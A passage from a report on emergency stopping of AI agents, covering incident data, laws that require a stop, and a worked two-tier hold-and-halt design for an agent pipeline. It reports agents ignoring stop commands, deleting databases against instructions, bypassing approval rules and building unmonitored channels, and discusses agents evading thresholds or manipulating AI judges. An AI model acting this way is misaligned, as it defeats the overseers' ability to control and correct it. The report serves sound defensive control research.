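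These numbers are rough. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was possible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. The ratings of autonomy were among the least reliable. The database also favours failures, since a stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to be recorded, so its share of failures is not the rate at which attempts to stop AI fail. Few of the cases resemble a software agent. Of the 30 highly autonomous systems that lacked the technology to stop, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and only 6 were software agents.

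Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked more closely at what users could do. They searched the same database and a second one for incidents involving agents, counting chatbots as agents, and kept 695. Two researchers identified 12 types of failure from the reports. They classified a fifth of the incidents independently, with high agreement, and then divided up the rest.

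In 60 incidents (9%), the failure was visible but users had no meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. Of these, 54 involved agents that worked largely on their own, or 22% of the 242 incidents with such agents. The other 6 were about 1% of the 453 incidents in which a person took part at each step (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from the size of such differences, because the databases contain only reported incidents. A higher share for agents that work alone is unsurprising, since their users have fewer chances to step in.

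A separate category covers 42 incidents, 17 of them involving highly autonomous agents, in which someone tried to intervene and failed. In one, a director at Meta watched an agent delete her email and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. The agent kept going until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages. An incident can belong to both categories, so adding the two counts could count some incidents twice.

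Some of these agents acted too quickly for an investigation window of thirty minutes, or any length, to help. A coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. An agent at a financial firm exported 45,000 customer records, and the system logged the export only after the data had left. To prevent such failures, the company has to deny the agent permission beforehand or block the action until someone approves it.

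Approval can fail too. At Amazon, a coding agent inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must approve changes, and took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. At another company, an agent deleted a live database although its user had told it to change nothing. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent treats a prohibition in its instructions as one request among others. A local hold therefore has to stop the agent regardless of what it decides.

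### What the law requires

The best-known legal duty, in the European Union's AI Act, requires the developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to let human overseers interrupt those systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. Companies using such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

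The Act does not define a safe state. For an agent, what counts as safe depends on what it was doing when it stopped, because a half-finished payment or database change may be worse than a complete one. No public authority may press a system's stop button itself. Authorities can have a system withdrawn from the market, and the European Commission can do the same for the general-purpose models that systems are built on.

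Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

| Law | Stopping requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers build in a stop, and users suspend a risky system | The user has reason to see a risk |
| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers fix, suspend or recall the system, and agencies can require suspension | A serious incident |
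| South Korea's informatization act | Heads of central agencies can request an emergency shutdown | Imminent harm to life or body |
| South Korea's AI act | A minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Regulators can suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a problem, or the case is serious |
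| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers limit or stop the service | A major security threat |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours | The customer disables the labelling of AI content |

Only the first three target a system in operation, while the rest mainly restrict a service or its use. The United States has no federal law of this kind. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents and require companies to preserve the model and its records.

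None of the seven laws sets up a timed investigation followed by a halt. The EU sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, but only for reporting serious incidents. A failed California bill came closer to a local hold. If a user showed two credible signs of crisis within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation.

Perez found that the main safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover decisions to delay or withhold a model, but not halting one that is already running. Microsoft's general AI standard is more useful here. In it, Microsoft asks developers to state how long it takes to roll back a system or turn off a feature everywhere, and a designer can use that figure as the time a halt takes.

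Stopping an agent can also require several companies to act at once. The model may run on one company's servers and the agent's program on another's, while the tools belong to a third. If the model's owner shuts off the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the customer shuts down the program, the model remains available to everyone else. Perez found no law that provides for stopping an agent at several of these points together or sets the order for doing so. The EU rules specify whom each company must notify, but do not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

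Under one proposal, processors would stop running unless their permission was regularly renewed. This has the same advantage as an automatic halt at the end of a window, but someone would still have to decide when to withhold permission, and on what evidence.

The laws also don't specify who may restart a stopped system or what they must show first. Anthropic had to work this out case by case in June 2026, when the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A method of bypassing its safeguards had prompted the order, and the company regained permission in stages after training a filter against that method. Perez proposes that every emergency stop order should state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. Each order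 would also expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is needed.

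## A two-tier stop for a pipeline of AI agents

None of the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic have described combines a local hold, a deadline for the responder and an automatic global halt. A company that runs many agents could build such a rule from the parts in the earlier sections. The illustrative example below does this for a pipeline of 1,000 agents. All the inputs are assumptions, and all the results are this report's own calculations.

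### The pipeline and its settings

The agents work around the clock in 50 cells of 20, for a total of 24,000 agent-hours a day. Each cell does one job, such as collecting data or writing code, and passes its output to other cells through shared storage.

People and detectors raise 40 triggers a day, of which 36 are false alarms and 4 are real faults. Responders clear half of the remaining false alarms every 4 minutes. A global halt loses 500 agent-hours of work, the same as stopping all 1,000 agents for half an hour.

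A real fault does 500 agent-hours of harm per minute without a hold. It still does 10 per minute while its cell is on hold, because other cells have already picked up some of its output. Harm includes the work of repairing the damage, so it can exceed the roughly 17 agent-hours that the whole pipeline produces in a minute.

| Part | Setting in this example |
|---|---|
| Cell | 20 agents with the same job and their own storage area and passwords |
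| Trigger | An alarm from a detector, or a report from a person or an agent |
| Local hold | A gate outside the agents blocks the cell's messages and outside actions within seconds, and other cells stop reading its recent output |
| Responder | One of two people on duty, neither of whom answers for the pipeline's output |
| Acknowledgement limit | 2 minutes for the first responder, then 3 minutes for the second |
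| Window | 25 minutes from acknowledgement |
| Expiry default | A timer outside the agents halts every cell |
| Override signals | The same kind of trigger in another cell, a failed hold, or interference with the monitoring |
| Backstop | 30 minutes from the first trigger, including repeat triggers from the same cell |
| Restart | One cell first, after a person has confirmed the cause and the clean-up |

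The length of the backstop depends on the escape time. Suppose output from a faulty cell reaches customers 40 minutes after the fault begins. If detectors need 5 minutes to notice the fault and a global halt takes 1 minute, a 30-minute backstop leaves 4 minutes to spare.

If the first person does not acknowledge the trigger, the system, unlike a fire panel, pages a second person before halting. With the cell on hold, the average loss from waiting 3 more minutes is about 4 agent-hours, counting both harm and idle agents, compared with 500 for a global halt. If the second person does not answer either, the pipeline halts 5 minutes after the trigger.

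### The cost with and without a local hold

With the cell on hold, the cost formula gives

T = (4 / ln 2) · ln[ 0.9 × (ln 2 / 4) × 500 / (0.1 × 10) ] ≈ 25 minutes

Changing the harm rate from 10 to 500 shortens this to about 2.6 minutes.

| Rule | Window | Global halts a day | Cost a day, in agent-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt at every trigger | None | 40 | 20,000 |
| Two-tier stop without a local hold | 2.6 min | 27 | 18,700 |
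| Two-tier stop with a local hold | 25 min | 4.5 | 3,200 |

Halting at every trigger would lose 20,000 of the day's 24,000 agent-hours if there were still 40 triggers a day. A stopped pipeline would probably raise fewer. If triggers came only while the agents were running, the loss would be about 11,000 agent-hours.

With a hold, the window reduces lost agent-hours by 84% compared with halting at once, while without one even the best window reduces them by only about 7%. The exact length also matters much less with a hold. Any window between 15 minutes and an hour would lose fewer than 4,500 agent-hours a day if the escape time allowed it. A company with limited engineering time should therefore build a working hold before it fine-tunes the window's length.

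The hold also idles the 20 agents in the cell during the investigation, a loss of about 100 agent-hours a day. Accounting for this lost time would shorten the best window by only 13 seconds.

A long window is dangerous if the hold does not work. If the hold fails for 5% of real faults and nobody notices until the window closes, the daily loss rises from 3,200 to about 5,700 agent-hours. If the hold always failed, the daily loss would be about 52,500 agent-hours, more than twice the pipeline's daily output. A failed hold is therefore one of the override signals, and the company should test holds regularly.

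Responders spend about 5 hours a day on investigations, but one person on duty is not enough because about one trigger in five arrives while another window is open. Only about one in fifty arrives while two are open, so two people can answer nearly every trigger promptly. This takes 48 hours of staffing a day for 5 hours of work. Toyota makes the same trade when it keeps team leaders free of production work.

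Real faults cause 4 of the 4.5 global halts, because the formula assumes that responders never resolve a real fault within the window. But some faults will be confined to one cell. If the responder has traced and withdrawn everything the cell produced, keeping only that cell on hold for 4 hours loses 80 agent-hours, compared with 500 for a global halt. Resolving two real faults a day this way would save at least 840 agent-hours. The responder should have to show where the output went, because a responder who wrongly believes the fault is confined would cancel a halt that the pipeline needs.

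### Holding a fault that has already spread

Agents can do damage well before a person has read the alert. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, measured this in a smart-home service whose assistant had read a corrupted schedule. When the alarm came, 15 seconds after the assistant began work, 7 wrong lamp commands had already gone out. Another 13 could still be prevented, but the first was due 7.6 seconds later. A responder could acknowledge the alert within the 2-minute limit and still be too late, so the hold has to start automatically.

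A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, lets an operator cancel one agent's tasks or every agent's. Stopping only the faulty agent often fails because other agents have already read its output. The same study compared several ways of containing a fault after an alarm, using the same workflows, and counted a run as clean if no contaminated action took effect after the alarm.

| Response to the alarm | Clean runs, out of 42 | Unfinished healthy work kept (median) |
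|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent (A2A) | 12 | 94% |
| Cancel every agent (A2A) | 42 | 0% |
| Quarantine everything the fault reached (Airlock) | 42 | 83% |
| Block only the necessary actions (Airlock) | 42 | 100% |

Airlock records which agent read what. After an alarm, it uses this record to trace where the faulty output went, then either quarantines every agent that used the output by pausing it, or blocks the smallest set of permissions that will prevent harm. In most workflows, the difference between the two methods was too small to be reliable. When the fault was spreading quickly, quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work, while blocking permissions kept all of it.

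These results support a hold that follows the data across cell boundaries. *Recursive Governance* illustrates this with a 2026 simulation of 17 agents, in which one failure blocked the six agents that depended on it and the other ten carried on. In the pipeline example, holding seven cells for every trigger would add about 700 agent-hours of downtime a day, which is still small compared with the downtime from halting every agent.

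The evidence comes from Airlock's developers, who exclude agents that adapt their behaviour to evade the controls. Most of their comparisons also assume that the alarm correctly identifies the source of the fault. Scale is another weakness, because the program that collects the logs fell 52 to 91 seconds behind when there were 63 of them. Only 1 of the 22 runs in these overload tests was clean. A pipeline with a log for each of its 50 cells would be close to that size, so its owner would need to divide the tracing among several programs.

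A record of what agents read is also incomplete if they can communicate by a route that nobody is watching. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents built their message board with shared passwords they were allowed to use, so each cell in the example has its own passwords and storage. An unexpected message between cells should cause an immediate global halt, because it means the boundaries the hold depends on have failed.

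### When a second trigger should halt everything

The fire code ends an investigation early if a second detector goes off. Copying that rule directly would work badly here. With 36 false alarms a day across the pipeline, the chance that at least one arrives during a full 25-minute window is

1 − exp(−36 × 25 / 1,440) ≈ 47%

Most windows close sooner, but the rule would still raise global halts from about 4.5 to nearly 8 a day. Detectors in a building, by contrast, rarely go off, so two signals within three minutes are unlikely to be a coincidence.

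In the example, the second trigger must therefore be of the same kind as the first and come from a different cell. If there are 50 equally likely kinds of false alarm, the chance of an accidental match during a full window falls to about 1.2%, and the rule causes roughly one unnecessary halt every nine days. In practice, some kinds would be more common than others. If one kind made up 30% of false alarms, a full window opened by that kind would have a 17% chance of a match. The company should fix that detector or require more matches from it before a global halt.

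### Faults shared by copies of one model

A matching trigger is especially informative when many agents use the same model, because copies of a model can all respond badly to the same input, whereas car workers at different stations make different mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this shared failure "monoculture collapse". It is particularly dangerous because agreement between the agents looks like confirmation.

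Suppose one of the day's four real faults affects every copy. Holding the first cell leaves 49 others running with the same fault, so the harm rate stays near 500. During a 25-minute window, that fault would do about 12,600 agent-hours of harm, and the day's total loss would rise from 3,200 to about 15,600. If a second cell raised the same trigger after 2 minutes, the override would bring the total down to about 4,000.

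Buying models from several companies may help less than it seems. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models in total, write 48 versions of the same program. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), many versions failed on the same inputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions more often than expected by chance.

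Better models may make the problem worse. In the simulated financial markets of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), failures were more closely correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. It is unknown whether this is true of other kinds of work. A designer can find out by giving the models in different cells the same difficult tasks and counting how often they fail together, which is more informative than counting suppliers.

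Shared software is another common cause. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults reported in 40 open-source projects for building agents and traced 22% to dependency drift, in which a change in an outside library or service breaks the code that uses it. If every cell installs the same update overnight, 50 cells could have the same fault by morning. Updating one cell first would keep the fault local, and a hold on that cell could contain it.

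### AI systems as responders

An AI system could start investigating within seconds, at any hour, and could handle more triggers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that agents can produce work faster than people can review it. It recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that load, the company should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

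How much a faster responder helps depends on whether the cell is on hold. Suppose an AI responder clears false alarms with a half-life of 1 minute and makes no more mistakes than a person. Each figure below uses the best window for that combination.

| | Person, 4-minute half-life | AI system, 1-minute half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Without a local hold | 18,700 agent-hours a day | 10,200 |
| With a local hold | 3,200 | 2,400 |

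Without a hold, using a fast AI system instead of a person to respond nearly halves the losses. But a person with a hold still does much better than an AI system without one. With a hold, replacing the person with the AI system saves about 850 agent-hours a day.

That saving would disappear if the AI system wrongly cleared about 4 percentage points more of the real faults than the person did, assuming each wrongly cleared fault caused a net loss of 5,000 agent-hours. With four real faults a day, that is roughly one extra mistake every six days.

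There are reasons to expect more mistakes. A responder built on the same model as the agents may miss their errors for the same reason they made them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes, which makes them worse judges of one another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that a model acting as judge favours models similar to itself. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone could manipulate an AI judge. A responder has to read the suspect agent's messages, which could contain text written to persuade it that nothing is wrong.

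Language models can also produce a convincing explanation without enough evidence. Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines*, identify this as a main risk of using the models to diagnose failures. They require the model to cite logs and past incidents, but still expect the people who approve its conclusions to show automation bias. A person who must confirm an AI system's diagnosis is therefore a weaker safeguard than one who investigates independently.

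Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI responder would wrongly clear faults in a pipeline like this one. Until a company has tested that with planted faults, it makes sense to give the responder more power to stop the pipeline than to let it continue. It could place a cell on hold, collect evidence and order a global halt. It could clear a trigger only if the fault was on a short list of harmless faults and an ordinary program confirmed the result, for instance by rerunning the failed check. A person would decide the other cases.

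Under that arrangement, most of the AI system's mistakes would waste time. A mistaken local hold wastes about 2 agent-hours if the responder clears it at the usual speed, and a mistaken global halt wastes 500. The company would still have to limit the number of halts, since a system that wrongly ordered two a day would lose more than it could save.

### Published proposals for agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a tiered system for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The triggers include a sudden rise in transactions and one group of agents taking most of the resources. The first tier charges fast-moving agents more or limits their requests. The last tier pauses all nonessential activity. Full operation resumes after someone has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

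This is close to a two-tier stop, but Tomašev and colleagues set no time limit after which a local restriction becomes a general pause, so a restriction could last indefinitely, like a straddle state on a stock exchange. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend changing the trigger conditions and keeping them secret, because agents may learn to stay just below a fixed threshold. Most industrial designs lack this precaution. The length of the window is less sensitive, and responders need to know it.

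*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) sets time limits on individual actions. In its example, an agent requests a bank transfer and a manager has 60 seconds to approve it. If the manager doesn't, the system can treat the missing approval as a violation and escalate it. MI9 has four levels of containment, and the researchers tested it on more than 1,000 synthetic scenarios. Its rules for delayed event records favour missing a violation over halting legitimate work by mistake, which the researchers consider the worse error. That may be right for stopping a bank's whole workflow, but a mistaken hold on a single cell loses 2 agent-hours in the pipeline example, which suggests that missing a violation is the worse error there.

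*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) likewise replaces a single off switch with several levels of containment. "Guardian agents" run beside the main agent and monitor it continuously. The proposal also calls for guarantees about how reliably operators can interrupt an agent. A designer could use such a guarantee to estimate how long a halt takes, provided someone tests it while the system is busy.

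Eshun and colleagues consider a different decision, whether to let software repair itself. Their design sorts repairs by risk. The software can retry a failed task without approval up to five times a day in each pipeline. To reload a section of missing data, it needs one person's approval and a diagnosis with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. It can recommend a change to a database's structure, but a person has to make the change. After a repair, the software repeats the check that failed and keeps monitoring for a set period before closing the incident.

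An approval gate protects the pipeline from a bad repair, but the original fault can continue while everyone waits for approval. Eshun and colleagues describe no timed halt for cases where nobody approves. Their gates would fit inside the window of a two-tier stop, which would limit the wait. Eshun and colleagues present their design as a recommendation and have not measured how it performs in use.

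### Restarting after a halt

Stopping every agent does not remove the data that the fault has already corrupted. In the smart-home tests, the late alarm came after the corrupted schedule had entered the assistant's memory. Zhan and colleagues found that the assistant gave no correct answers after that in any of the 55 runs, whichever containment method they used. An agent that restarts with the same memory can reintroduce the fault within seconds.

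Some agents may also still be running. An agent can create others to help it, and Reid and colleagues warn that these can continue unnoticed after someone shuts down the first. They recommend passing every shutdown on to the agents that the stopped agent created. They also recommend giving each agent a maximum lifetime, so that it eventually stops even if it misses the signal.

In the example, the responder therefore has to identify the cause, remove contaminated files and memories, and confirm that no agents or pending actions remain from before the halt before anything restarts. One cell restarts first, with restricted permissions, and the others follow if it runs normally. Someone who is not responsible for the pipeline's output approves the restart.

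These checks increase the agent-hours lost in each halt. If they kept the whole pipeline idle for another half hour, each halt would lose 1,000 agent-hours and the daily loss would rise to about 5,500. The best window would lengthen by one half-life, to 29 minutes, but it would run past the backstop if the responder took the full 5 minutes to acknowledge. Restarting unaffected cells early would save more agent-hours than lengthening the window.

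### Faults that should skip the window

The window suits faults that spread slowly, can be undone and are quick to recognise. Many ordinary software faults are like this. Shah and colleagues attribute 28% of the faults in their sample to data that wasn't in the format a component expected. A responder can often see such a mismatch in the logs and run the task again. The window also suits runaway repetition. Paul and Nandy describe a system that spent $2,400 over a weekend by repeatedly retrying a failed request. If the spending was even over 48 hours, the system would have spent about $21 during a 25-minute window.

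Other faults need a different response, because the damage would occur before the responder finished or because the hold cannot be trusted.

| Fault | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent requests a payment, deletion or publication that nobody can reverse | Block the action until someone approves it | Even an immediate halt may come too late |
| An agent breaks out of its permitted environment or uses stolen passwords | Global halt | It may be able to get around the hold |
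| Agents communicate across cells by an unauthorised route | Global halt | The fault may no longer be confined to one cell |
| Someone or something disables the gate, the timer or the logs | Global halt | The responder can no longer tell what is happening |
| The same fault appears in two cells | Global halt | Every copy may have it |
| An agent controlling equipment puts a person in danger | Put the equipment into a safe state at once | A few seconds may be enough to cause an injury |

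The global halt must let some operations finish instead of switching everything off at once, since some equipment is dangerous to stop halfway through a movement. Designers should decide in advance which operations these are, such as database changes, and set a short time limit for finishing them.

Operators can use the cost model to decide which other serious faults should skip the window. In the example, a window with a hold loses about 81 agent-hours per trigger, compared with 500 for an immediate halt. If one in ten triggers of a given kind is real, that kind should skip the window when waiting would add more than about 4,200 agent-hours of damage per real fault. If half are real, the threshold is much lower because fewer of the immediate halts would be unnecessary.

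Every fault on the list also needs an accurate detector. If detectors triggered two more immediate global halts a day, and nine in ten were false alarms, the company would lose another 1,000 agent-hours a day. That loss might be acceptable for signs of a break-out, but managers would be under pressure to switch the detector off.
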